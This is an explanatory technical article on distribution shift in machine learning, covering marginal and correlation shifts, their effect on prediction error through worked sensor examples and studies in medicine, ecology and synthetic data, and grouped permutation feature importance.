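The CFPB concludes that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms, a much less certain figure than the number of wrong scores. National Mortgage News reported in *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* that Equifax agreed to pay $725,000 to settle with New York's attorney general and reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers for corrections they made for their customers. Manins (2026), in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, reports a much larger settlement of a class action covering around 4 million people.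 Equifax denies wrongdoing in that case. A federal judge gave the class-action settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

In breast cancer screening, the change came partly from new equipment. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that reads mammograms and selects women to recall for further tests. The features here are pixels, and a new machine can change the distribution of many of them at once. On past mammograms from five UK screening services, the system recalled 6.3% of women when the images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% when they came from a newer Hologic model.

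Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had chosen its thresholds using data from about 2016. After two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the scores still separated cancers from healthy cases, but the thresholds no longer suited the scores.

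New thresholds lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The team had aimed for rates at most two percentage points above the first reader's, but at the second service the gap was still more than five points. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to new devices, changes in how human readers worked, and differences between the groups of women, so the trial can't show how much the devices contributed.

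A retrospective study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one algorithm on images from three types of device. With a threshold chosen for each device, the algorithm flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms. Even then, using the algorithm alone would have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' consensus meetings as current practice does.

A marginal shift that coincides with a drop in performance did not necessarily cause it. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to predict which patients will die or go to hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from 2016 and 2020. The distributions of 19 inputs, including hospital stays, office visits, telephone consultations and laboratory results, had shifted markedly, mostly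 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among patients scored in the top tenth for risk, the share who died or went to hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false positives rose by about 18,288.

But the outcome had become rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of all patients. The score always places about a tenth of patients in the high-risk group, so a rarer outcome means more false positives even if the ranking is just as good. In 2016, the top tenth contained about 48% of the patients who had the outcome. If that figure had stayed the same, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced the share of high-risk patients who had the outcome from 18.3% to about 14.4%, which is nearly the whole decline.

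Kolla and colleagues also retrained the score without the shifted inputs, and performance fell just as much. If the outcome counts as another column, the loss came mainly from a marginal shift in the outcome, not in the 19 inputs. The AUC stayed stable here too, although predicted risks no longer matched observed risks among the highest-risk patients.

### Are marginal shifts the easy kind?

Marginal shifts are the easiest kind to see if someone plots every column and has plenty of data, but many monitoring systems reduce each column to a few summary numbers. A system that tracks only the mean misses four of the five faults in the table for sensor a, including the most damaging. The neural network in Barrabés and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore compares several properties of each feature, such as its standard deviation, median, histogram and cumulative distribution (the share of values at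 or below each level).

Ordinary variation can also hide a shift. Kelly and colleagues found that the recall rate and the number of cancers varied considerably from week to week at the London sites. Screening detected cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so a few weeks of data contained too few cases to show reliably whether the system's accuracy was changing.

It is also hard to judge which visible shifts matter. Suppose sensor a's readings originally had two decimal places and are now rounded to whole numbers. Only about one in a hundred was already a whole number, so the total variation distance between the old and new marginals is about 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. Yet the mean squared error rises by only 0.08. An offset of 2 produces a smaller distance, 0.68, but raises the error about fifty times as much.

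Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, but the monitoring system detected no shift. The system compared the model's predictions rather than the individual columns, so the troponin values may have changed without affecting the predictions much.

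At another hospital, the monitoring system did detect shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two common blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting). After these shifts, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases was 0.12 lower. Some of the shifts that Subasri and colleagues studied coincided with changes in how many patients died, so the tests may not explain the whole drop. Still, an analyst who watched only for new equipment would have checked the troponin column and missed the change in BNP and D-dimer orders.

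## Correlation shifts: familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

A correlation shift can ruin a model's predictions even if every feature keeps its usual average, spread and range. For example, if a recording fault delays sensor a's readings by one hour and sensor b's by two, the model adds two old readings that are unrelated to each other and to the present outcome. Its mean squared error rises by 5.8, while always predicting the average outcome would raise it by only 3.8.

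A change in the world can also worsen a model's predictions, even if the instruments are accurate and the outcome still depends on the features in the same way. The model may have learned imprecise weights for features that used to move together, or it may use one feature as a substitute for another. The new data may also contain combinations of values that rarely occurred in the training data.

### Imprecise weights

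Strong correlation between features makes it hard to learn how much each one contributes. Sensors a and b nearly always rise and fall together, so the reference data contain very little evidence about what happens when only one rises.

Suppose a regression on a small sample gives 1.5a + 0.5b instead of a + b. Its predictions are wrong by half the difference between a and b. In the reference data that difference has a variance of 0.2, so the mistake adds only 0.05 to the mean squared error. If the correlation falls to zero, the variance of the difference rises to 2 and the added error to 0.5. If the correlation reverses to −0.9, the added error is 0.95.

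Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give a general formula for least squares, the method that chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data. If the model has the right form and the averages of the features do not change, the expected squared error in deployment exceeds the noise variance σ² by about

(σ²/n) × [1 + tr(Σp⁻¹Σq)].

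Here n is the number of training records, and Σp and Σq are the covariance matrices of the features in the reference and deployment data. Each matrix lists the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 1 comes from estimating the intercept, and the trace comes from estimating the weights.

For a regression on a and b, the trace is 2 if their correlation stays at 0.9, 10.5 if it falls to 0 and 19.1 if it reverses to -0.9. With 100 reference records and a noise variance of 1, the imprecise weights therefore add about 0.02, 0.11 or 0.19 to the squared error. The table gives the trace for other correlations.

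| Correlation in the reference data | Trace if it holds | Trace if it vanishes | Trace if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 100.5 | 199 |

The effect of a correlation shift depends heavily on its direction. If a model was trained on independent features, the trace stays at 2 whatever their correlation later becomes, because each feature varied separately in the training data. If the correlation rises from 0.5 in training to 0.9 in deployment, the trace falls to 1.5, so the predictions get slightly better.

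This kind of damage shrinks as the training data grow. With 10,000 records instead of 100, even a complete reversal adds only 0.002. The damage matters mostly for small datasets and for those with many nearly redundant features.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that ordinary maximum likelihood, which here amounts to least squares, is already optimal when the model has the right form. Hou and Zheng likewise note that reweighting, which gives more influence to the training records that resemble the deployment data, does not improve on least squares in the cases they analyse.

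One of Hou and Zheng's methods rescales the predictions to match the mean and variance of the outcome in deployment, when an outside source such as a census supplies them. For the regression with weights 1.5 and 0.5, after the correlation has vanished, the rescaling multiplies both weights by 0.89 and reduces the added error from 0.5 to 0.42. Most of the added error remains because the weights are still in the wrong proportion.

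### A feature that stands in for another

Suppose the model uses only sensor a, perhaps because nobody installed b or an engineer dropped it as redundant. The outcome is still a + b plus noise. When a rises by one unit, b rises by 0.9 on average, so least squares fits a slope of 1.9 for a. Of this, 1 is a's own effect and 0.9 is b's effect, misattributed to a.

The next table shows this model's errors as the correlation changes. They exclude the noise in the outcome, which is the same throughout.

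| Correlation of a and b in deployment | Best slope for a | Squared error with slope 1.9 | Excess over the best slope | Squared error of always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 3.43 | 3.24 | 0.2 |

When the correlation vanishes, the model is barely better than a constant guess. When it reverses, a and b nearly cancel out, so the outcome hardly varies. The model still predicts large swings, and its error is 17 times that of the constant guess.

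Unlike imprecise weights, this problem doesn't go away with more training data, because 1.9 is the best slope for the reference distribution. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) assumes that the same weights minimise the error in training and in deployment. This assumption holds for a regression on both sensors but not for one on sensor a alone.

If b was never recorded, the shift can't be detected from the features, because a is the only column in the data and its distribution has not changed. An analyst with only that column would see concept drift, since the same reading of a now goes with different outcomes. Adding b would show that this is a correlation shift and that the relation between features and outcome has not changed.

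Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, proves an identity that gives the size of the change in slope. The paper is about artificial data that researchers analyse in place of real data, but the mathematics is the same. For two variables x and y whose variances are equal in p and q, the slopes of the regression of y on x differ by

|β(p) − β(q)| = ‖Σp − Σq‖ / (√2 × variance of x),

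where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The identity follows from the definition of the slope, which is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x.

In Riasat's example, two standard Gaussian variables have correlation ρ in one dataset and −ρ in the other. Each variable has the same histogram in both datasets, but the slope of one variable on the other changes from ρ to −ρ. For sensors a and b, ρ is 0.9, so the norm is 2.55 and the slope of b on a changes by 1.8. The best slope in the table also falls by 1.8, from 1.9 to 0.1, and squaring that change gives the excess error of 3.24.

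Models may rely on a stand-in even when the real cause is available. In the Colored MNIST images that Ye and colleagues used, the digit's shape is always visible, but colour is easier to learn. With the match rates from the earlier example, a classifier that uses only colour is right 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing.

### Hidden extrapolation

Readings of 2 from sensor a and −2 from sensor b are each within the sensor's usual range, but they practically never occur together in the reference data. When a reads 2, b averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so −2 is almost nine standard deviations below that average. A model that predicts for this pair is extrapolating, and checking each sensor's range separately would not reveal it.

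Such pairs become common after a correlation shift. In 99% of the reference records, a and b differ by less than 1.15. If the correlation vanishes, 42% of the deployment records have a larger gap, and if it reverses, 55% do.

Extrapolation does no harm when the model's formula also holds for the new combinations, but we cannot tell from the reference data whether it does. Suppose a and b measure the speeds of two parts, and a difference in speed produces friction, so the true outcome is a + b + (a − b)² plus noise. In the reference data, the two speeds are nearly equal, so the friction term hardly varies. A linear model that omits this term has an extra squared error of only 0.08, which is easy to overlook next to a noise variance of 1. The extra error rises to 11.2 if the correlation vanishes and to 41.8 if the correlation reverses.

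A linear model that only approximates the truth has no single correct set of weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines the best linear approximation under the deployment distribution, so the best weights change when that distribution does. In the friction example, the best intercept rises from 0.2 to 2 when the correlation vanishes, but the linear model still cannot fit the individual peaks.

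Decision trees have a different difficulty, even when the outcome is just a + b. Among reference records with a close to 2, fewer than two in a thousand have b below 0.5, so the lowest outcome a tree can learn for such values of a is about 2.5. If a is 2 and b is −2, the true sum is 0, but the tree still predicts at least about 2.5.

### Evidence from models of where species live

Ecologists have studied these problems for longer than most machine-learning researchers, because they often train models on one region's climate and apply them to another region or the future. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013), in *Collinearity*, give an example of a stand-in feature. If plant growth depends only on rainfall, but temperature is correlated with rainfall in the training region, a model may use temperature instead. It will then wrongly predict a change in growth when the climate warms and rainfall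 stays the same.

Dormann and colleagues found that some correlations between climate variables vary by 0.2 over several decades at the same place, and a few change sign. Strong correlations with a physical cause are steadier. For example, the correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air is about 0.8 at the four weather stations they examined and varies by only 0.1.

Dormann and colleagues measured the effect on predictions by simulating data with 21 features, 20 of them in four groups of five correlated features. The outcome depended on one to six features, through formulas ranging from a straight line to squares and products. They trained 23 kinds of model and tested them on new data in which the correlations were the same, slightly stronger, slightly weaker, weaker only at high values, or absent.

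Slight changes in the correlations made little difference. When the correlations disappeared or weakened only at high values, errors rose substantially, most of all for models whose training data had the strongest correlations. Every method was affected, but a reference model that started from the true formula and only had to estimate its weights did well throughout, since its errors came almost entirely from noise.

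Ridge regression was among the better methods. It penalises large weights, which pulls the weights of correlated features towards each other. This works well on the machine, where a and b contribute equally. But if the outcome were 2a and b had no effect, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights would give 1.45a + 0.45b, even with unlimited data. This would add 0.06 to the squared error in the reference data, 0.51 if the correlation vanished and 0.95 if it reversed.

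Dropping one of any two strongly correlated features also did well in the simulations. Dormann and colleagues found that correlations above about 0.7 in absolute value began to distort models severely, which agrees with the sharp rise of the trace above that level. However, whether dropping a feature helps depends on its effect on the outcome. With 100 reference records and a noise variance of 1, keeping both a and b adds about 0.11 to the prediction error when their correlation vanishes. Dropping b adds 1.81, because the model then uses a as a substitute for b. If b had no effect on the outcome, dropping it would reduce the added error from 0.11 to 0.01.

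Real species records give weaker evidence for both the damage and the remedy. *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2019) modelled the ranges of 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials with Maxent, a widely used program that predicts where a species lives from places where people have found it. For each species, the researchers divided the records into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. In one version each group covered a separate region, and in the other each group was spread across the whole range.

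Applying the models to a new region lowered their AUC by about 0.05. Larger changes in the correlations between climate variables were associated with slightly lower accuracy, with an AUC about 0.01 lower for each additional standard deviation of change. Climates unlike those in the training data had an effect of the same size. Feng and colleagues also compared randomly chosen sets of variables with sets that excluded strongly correlated pairs, and found no difference in accuracy.

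This study is closer to practice than a simulation, but it can't isolate a correlation shift. Different regions have different temperatures and rainfall, so the marginals changed too. The regions may also differ in ways the climate variables don't capture, such as competing species.

In the preprint *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, Chen, Liang and Feng simulated the two kinds of change separately. They varied the correlation between two features from 0.9 to −0.9 while holding their ranges fixed, and also moved the features beyond their training ranges. Prediction errors doubled when the correlation changed by more than 0.9, and also when the features moved moderately beyond their training ranges.

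Chen and colleagues also compared linear regression with random forests, which had larger errors under both kinds of change. So a more flexible method does not protect against a correlation shift. The comparison favours regression, though, because they gave it the correct features and the true relation had the form it assumes. In the friction example, where the linear formula is wrong, a random forest might do better.

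The two kinds of change interacted. When the features moved slightly beyond their training ranges, a change in correlation had less effect on the forests' errors and on those of regressions trained on data with medium or strong correlations. For the forests, this interaction disappeared after larger moves, mainly because they predict the same value for everything beyond the edge of the training data.

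### Extremes that coincide

Two features can keep their marginals and correlation but still become extreme together much more often. Riasat demonstrates the effect of dependence with two sets of 100,000 simulated records, one using a Gaussian copula and the other a t-copula. Each feature follows the standard bell curve in both sets, and the two copulas have the same correlation parameter. The histograms are indistinguishable, but joint extremes are much more common with the t-copula because a shared random factor occasionally makes all the features extreme at once.

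The machine's sensors t and u show how large the effect can be. In the reference data they are independent, so they exceed their 99th percentiles together in one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. Suppose they come to follow a t-copula with a correlation parameter of zero and four degrees of freedom, which control how often the shared factor is extreme. Their correlation is still exactly zero, but they now exceed their 99th percentiles together nine or ten times a week.

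*Tail dependence* is the probability that one feature is extreme when the other is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" rises. For a Gaussian copula, it is zero unless the correlation is 1. For a t-copula with four degrees of freedom, it is 0.08 when the correlation parameter is zero and 0.63 when it is 0.9.

Tail dependence matters most when a system fails only if several things go wrong at once. If an engineer multiplied two 1% risks to estimate the chance of a double failure, the estimate would be correct for the reference data but too low by a factor of nine after this shift. Riasat's covariance measure would be zero here, and the paper states that tail dependence is beyond its scope.

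### Generated data with the wrong correlations

Researchers increasingly analyse artificial data instead of real data, for example to protect patients' privacy. If the generator reproduces the distribution of each column but not the relationships between columns, anyone who trains a model on the artificial data and applies it to real cases will encounter a correlation shift.

Riasat tested five generated datasets. Two imitated a set of 60,000 clothing images, each reduced to 50 numbers. One of these came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and generates new records from them. The other came from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances as the real data. Two more datasets imitated the activity of 100 genes in 1,111 breast tumours. One came from Splatter, a program that simulates each gene without modelling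 its links to others. The other came from Poisson thinning, which randomly subsamples the real counts and so keeps most of the links. The last dataset imitated the activity of 50 genes in 113 samples from Alzheimer's research, using a Gaussian distribution with no correlations.

The table compares them with the real data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the values are medians over all features. The last column shows how far the data's main direction of variation, found by principal component analysis, has turned.

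| Generated data | KS distance | Covariance difference | Turn of the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, VAE | 0.090 | 4.92 | 11° |
| Clothing, Gaussian | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.3° |
| Tumour genes, Splatter | 0.127 | 249.79 | 87° |
| Tumour genes, Poisson thinning | 0.110 | 88.35 | 12° |
| Alzheimer's genes, Gaussian without correlations | 0.260 | 49.35 | 4° |

The tumour data are the most convincing case. Splatter and Poisson thinning match the individual genes about equally well, but Splatter rotates the main direction by almost 90 degrees. When Riasat regressed one gene on each of nine others, at least five of the nine slopes had the wrong sign in Splatter's data, compared with at most two after Poisson thinning.

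On the clothing images, the VAE's pictures look more like clothes than the Gaussian's, but its correlations are further from the real ones. The VAE scores 72 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of realism for which lower is better, and the Gaussian scores 192. Riasat also reports reversed slopes for the VAE, but these are less informative because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. The real slopes are therefore zero apart from rounding, and their signs have no meaning. The size of the VAE's slopes, up to 0.66, is better evidence of a problem.

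Riasat judges whether a covariance difference is too large by dividing it by the gap between the two largest variances along the principal directions, and treats a ratio below 1 as stable. A theorem guarantees that the sine of the angle by which the main direction turns is at most twice this ratio, but this bound can be loose. In the paper's example, two features have variances of 3 and 1, and their covariance changes from 0 to 0.5. The main direction turns by 13°, while the bound is 45°. The paper's unstable example uses a covariance of 2.5, but two features with these variances cannot have a covariance above 1.73. At that limit, the main direction turns by 30°.

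The threshold of 1 also gives odd results on the generated data. The Alzheimer's generator doesn't model any correlations, yet its ratio is only 0.18, because one direction dominates the data and the missing correlations have little effect on the ratio. For Poisson thinning, the paper's tables list a ratio of 1.53, above the threshold, but the covariance difference of 88.35 and the gap of 121.67 give 0.73, below it. The slopes and directions are therefore more reliable evidence than the classification into stable and unstable.

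None of these comparisons is a pure correlation shift, because the KS distances show that the individual features also changed somewhat. Riasat also did not train predictive models on the generated data and test them on real outcomes, so the experiments show wrong slopes and directions but not how much worse predictions would become.

### New combinations of known parts in language

In language, a correlation shift can occur when familiar parts of sentences appear in new combinations. For example, a language model may have learned from questions about who directed one film and who produced another, and then be asked who produced the first. Every word in the new question is familiar, and the rules for answering it have not changed.

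Keysers, Schärli and colleagues built a test of this kind in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020). Their models had to translate questions into database queries. The researchers divided the examples so that individual words and grammatical rules were about equally frequent in training and testing, while the combinations differed as much as possible. This is close to a correlation shift, with parts of sentences in place of sensor readings. The neural networks of the time translated more than 95% of the questions correctly with a random division, but fewer than 20% with this one.

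Drozdov and colleagues later overcame this failure in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), reaching 95% on the same divisions. They prompted a large language model to break each question into smaller parts and showed it training examples relevant to those parts. But the model was pretrained on a large share of the web, which contains far more combinations than the training examples do. Its success may therefore come partly from similar questions in its pretraining data and partly from a better ability to combine parts.

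### When a correlation shift does no harm

A correlation shift doesn't affect a model's performance if it involves only features that neither the model nor the outcome depends on. For example, if t and u become strongly correlated, the rule a + b works as well as before.

When the model uses the affected features, its squared error stays the same if the readings are correct, the formula also holds for the new combinations, and the weights are accurate. The rule a + b meets all three conditions, so its error stays the same even if the correlation between a and b reverses.

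Some shifts help a flawed model. If the correlation between a and b rises from 0.9 to 1, the squared error of the model that uses only a falls from 0.19 to 0.01, because a then determines b exactly.

The distribution of predictions may still change. The engineer in the earlier example inspects the machine when the prediction exceeds 3.2, which happens in 5% of minutes. If the correlation between a and b vanishes, high readings coincide less often and the share falls to 1.2%. If the correlation reverses, the prediction almost never exceeds 3.2. The model is as accurate as before, but it predicts fewer high outcomes because fewer occur.

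R², a common measure of accuracy, can also fall when prediction errors have not grown. It is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. With a noise variance of 1, the rule a + b has an R² of 79% in the reference data, 67% when the correlation vanishes and 17% when it reverses. Its average squared error is 1 in all three cases. R² falls only because the outcome varies less, so the same noise makes up a larger share of its variance.

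## Locally preserved correlation shifts: intact groups, broken links

When sensors a and b share a slow data logger, only the pairing between their readings and those from s is wrong. The best-documented cases of such wrong pairings come from laboratories that attached one animal's or patient's measurements to another's record.

### A block of zeros in the covariance matrix

If we list the altered features C first and the unaltered features S second, the covariance matrix of the reference data splits into four blocks:

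Σp = [ Σ_C, Σ_CS ; Σ_SC, Σ_S ]

Σ_C holds the variances and covariances within C, and Σ_S those within S. The other two blocks mirror each other and hold the covariances between the groups. When the groups lose all their links, these two blocks become zero and the rest of the matrix stays the same:

Σq = [ Σ_C, 0 ; 0, Σ_S ]

On the machine, the shared delay changes the correlations of a, b and s as follows.

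| | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 → 0 |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 → 0 |
| s | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 1 |

In the simulation by Barrabés and colleagues that alters 200 of 1,000 features, 339,500 of the 499,500 feature pairs keep their covariance and the other 160,000 lose it.

An analyst can always set the whole block to zero, because the result describes two independent groups, but removing a single link may be impossible. For example, no set of readings can have a correlation of 0.9 between a and b, 0.5 between a and s, and zero between b and s. Given the first two correlations, b follows a so closely that its correlation with s must be at least 0.07.

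The block shuffle that Barrabés and colleagues use produces the same matrix from real data without assuming a form for the distribution. Here are four minutes of invented readings before and after shuffling, with each pair in the order a, b.

| Minute | s | True a and b | Same order for both | Separate orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.5, −0.3 | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.2, −1.1 |
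| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1, 0.4 | −1.4, −1.1 | −1.4, 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −1.4, −1.1 | −0.5, −0.3 | −0.5, 0.4 |

When a and b are reordered in the same way, they still never differ by more than 0.3. The four pairs are the true pairs in a different sequence, so any statistic of these pairs that ignores row order is unchanged. But each pair is now matched with a value of s from another minute, so if the minutes are independent, the covariance between the groups is zero apart from chance variation.

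Many real faults affect only some of the records. If a fraction m of the rows receives values from the wrong record, every covariance between the groups is multiplied by 1 − m. For example, if the logger is late in 20% of minutes, the correlations of a and b with s fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

### What a shared fault costs

Suppose the logger delays both a and b by one hour. The model then adds two old readings, and their sum has a variance of 3.8. The current sum, which determines the outcome, has the same variance. The two sums are independent, so the mean squared error rises by 7.6.

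This is more than the 5.8 that results when a is one hour late and b is two hours late. There, the two old readings are independent, so a high value of one often coincides with a low value of the other, and their sum has a variance of only 2. With a shared delay, the readings are high or low together, and the model makes extreme predictions at the wrong times.

The ranking reverses if the outcome is a − b plus noise and the model predicts a − b. For example, a and b could be the pressures on either side of a filter, with the outcome depending on the drop between them. The two pressures rise and fall together, so their difference varies little, and an hour-old difference is always close to the current one. If the readings come from different hours, the model subtracts two unrelated pressures.

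| Model and outcome | Only a shuffled | Only b shuffled | Both, same order | Both, separate orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| a − b | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

For any linear model whose errors were uncorrelated with the features before the fault, the rise in mean squared error is

same order: 2 × V

separate orders: V + the sum over C of w_i² σ_i²

Here w_i is the model's weight for feature i, σ_i² is that feature's variance, and V = wᵀΣ_C w is the variance of C's total contribution to the prediction. When the weighted features reinforce each other, as in a + b, V exceeds the sum of their separate variances and the shared order does more damage. Separate orders do more damage when the weighted features offset each other, as in a − b.

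The formulas also imply that a shared order never does more than twice the damage of separate orders, though it can do far less. If the correlation between a and b were 0.99, the figures for a − b would be 0.04 with a shared order and 2.02 with separate orders.

The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its harm. The shared delay causes a shift of 0.153 nats and the separate delays cause one of 0.983 nats, yet the smaller shift does more damage to the model that adds a and b, because the divergence depends only on the features, not on how a model combines them.

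The rise of 0.4 for a − b looks harmless mainly because the outcome varies so little. Always predicting the average outcome would raise the error by only 0.2. In both rows of the table, the shared delay makes the model exactly twice as bad as a constant guess, so its predictions are worthless. Whether an added error of 0.4 matters depends on what the predictions are for.

The same joint distribution of the five readings can also arise without damage, for example when a slow logger delays s, t and u while a and b arrive on time.

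A less accurate model can be safer when the logger for a and b is slow. A model that uses only s does best by predicting s itself, with a squared error of 2.8 on top of the noise. The slow logger does not affect it, so it does much better than the model that adds a and b, whose error has risen by 7.6.

The ranking of the two models reverses when engineers remove the coupling between s and the other two parts. The model that adds a and b remains as accurate as before, while the error of the model that uses s rises from 2.8 to 4.8, above the 3.8 of a constant guess.

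### Grouped permutation importance

A standard method for explaining models also measures how much this kind of recording fault increases prediction error. *Permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the rise in a model's loss (any measure of prediction error, such as squared error) when an analyst shuffles one column without changing the model. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) extends the idea to several columns at once.

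Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define it for any model f and any group of features G as

GPFI(G) = E[L(f(X̃_G, X_−G), Y)] − E[L(f(X), Y)]

L is the loss, Y is the outcome and X_−G contains the features outside the group. X̃_G has the same joint distribution as the group's true values but is independent of the outcome and the other features. In practice, an analyst shuffles the group's columns in one shared order and averages the loss over several shuffles.

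The first term is therefore the loss under a locally preserved correlation shift with C = G, if the shift is a recording fault that breaks all links between the two groups. If the fault affects only part of the data, the loss rises in proportion to the share affected. On the machine, the importance of {a, b} is 7.6, so a logger that is late in 20% of minutes adds 1.52 to the mean squared error.

An engineer can calculate these figures before anything goes wrong. Au and colleagues note that analysts may group features using the data, for example by correlation, or using knowledge of the subject. To anticipate faults, it is useful to group features that can fail together because they share a logger, a database table or an outside supplier.

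Adding up the importance of single features doesn't give the importance of the group. The single-feature scores sum to 4 for both models, but the group's score is 7.6 for the model that adds a and b and 0.4 for the model that subtracts them.

Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, found large gaps of this sort in a recommendation model at Pinterest while looking for features to remove. Their formulas apply one permutation to a whole set of features. They took 189 small groups of features that, when shuffled individually, did not lower the AUC for predicting whether users would open a closer view of an image. The individual changes added up to a 6.554% improvement in the AUC, but shuffling all 189 groups together improved it by 3.084%.

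For predicting clicks, the individual effects added up to a 10.698% fall in AUC, but the joint shuffle raised AUC by 1.996%. The joint shuffle lowered PR-AUC, which gives more weight to rare positive cases, by 3.769%. So whether the model relied on these features depended on the measure as well as on the grouping.

Arun and colleagues also tried to divide the joint effect among its members by adding the groups in 20 different orders. The total hardly varied, with a standard error of 0.008 percentage points, but the individual shares were much less stable. Only 53 of the 176 groups that had scored above zero individually made a positive contribution in all 20 orders. One reason is that some features enter the model in two places, and no division of credit between the two copies is better than another.

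The scores were useful for screening but did not replace a live test. In a search model with 111 features, the researchers proposed removing 32, 48 or 59 of them and retrained a model for each option. All three versions passed every offline check, including a joint perturbation that replaced the features with empty values. The version without 59 features failed a secondary check on live traffic, so Pinterest removed 48. A model can adapt to missing features when it is retrained, but not when a recording fault occurs, so this outcome is weak evidence of how well the scores forecast faults.

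Robustness tests often corrupt cells one by one. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes a test that replaces each value, with a fixed probability, by another value from the same column. At a probability of 10%, this adds about 0.4 to the error of the model that sums a and b. A shared logger that is late in 10% of minutes adds 0.76, because it makes both readings wrong at the same time. A test that corrupts cells separately can therefore underestimate the error a shared fault adds by almost half.

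### The objection that shuffling creates impossible inputs

Shuffling can produce impossible records. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the further examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

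Hooker and Mentch show how this distorts the scores in a simulation where the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features have a weight of 1, and two of those five follow a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9. All other pairs are independent. A linear model ranks the features correctly. Random forests and neural networks rank the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

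They trace the problem to hidden extrapolation, as in the earlier example that paired a high reading from a with a low one from b. In a second simulation, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with it. Shuffling x₂ creates points that combine, for example, a high x₁ with a low x₂. For such a point, each tree averages training records in which both features are high or both are low, so the forest's prediction changes with x₂ and the irrelevant feature appears important.

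Grouping prevents some of the impossible records. If sex and pregnancy status are in the same group, shuffling them together never creates a pregnant man, but it may create a pregnant 80-year-old if age is outside the group. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that grouping does not eliminate unrealistic inputs. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable.

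One remedy is to draw the new values conditionally, so that they fit the rest of the record. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to follow a normal distribution and predict it from the others. They then shuffle only the prediction errors and transform the result back. If the features have a Gaussian copula, the new records provably follow the same distribution as the originals. Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model after removing or shuffling a feature.

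Unlike the original scores, the conditional scores from these methods measure the information that only the feature or group can supply. For a alone, the score on the machine falls from 2 to 0.37, because b and s together already predict most of a. For {a, b}, it falls from 7.6 to 5.6. Since the new values fit the other features perfectly, the joint distribution of the features doesn't change, and there is no shift. A conditional score therefore measures the harm from a recording fault that comparing p with q could not reveal.

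Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend unconditional sampling. They distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two are usually equal, but an analyst can ask what the algorithm would produce if some inputs differed from the true features. Changing one input does not change the others, so the others should keep their usual joint distribution, regardless of causal relations in the outside world.

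Their paper is about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, but computing them requires the same choice between conditional and unconditional sampling. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal and the algorithm returns the value of the first. The second feature then receives a Shapley value of plus or minus a quarter with conditional sampling, even though the algorithm ignores it, and zero with unconditional sampling.

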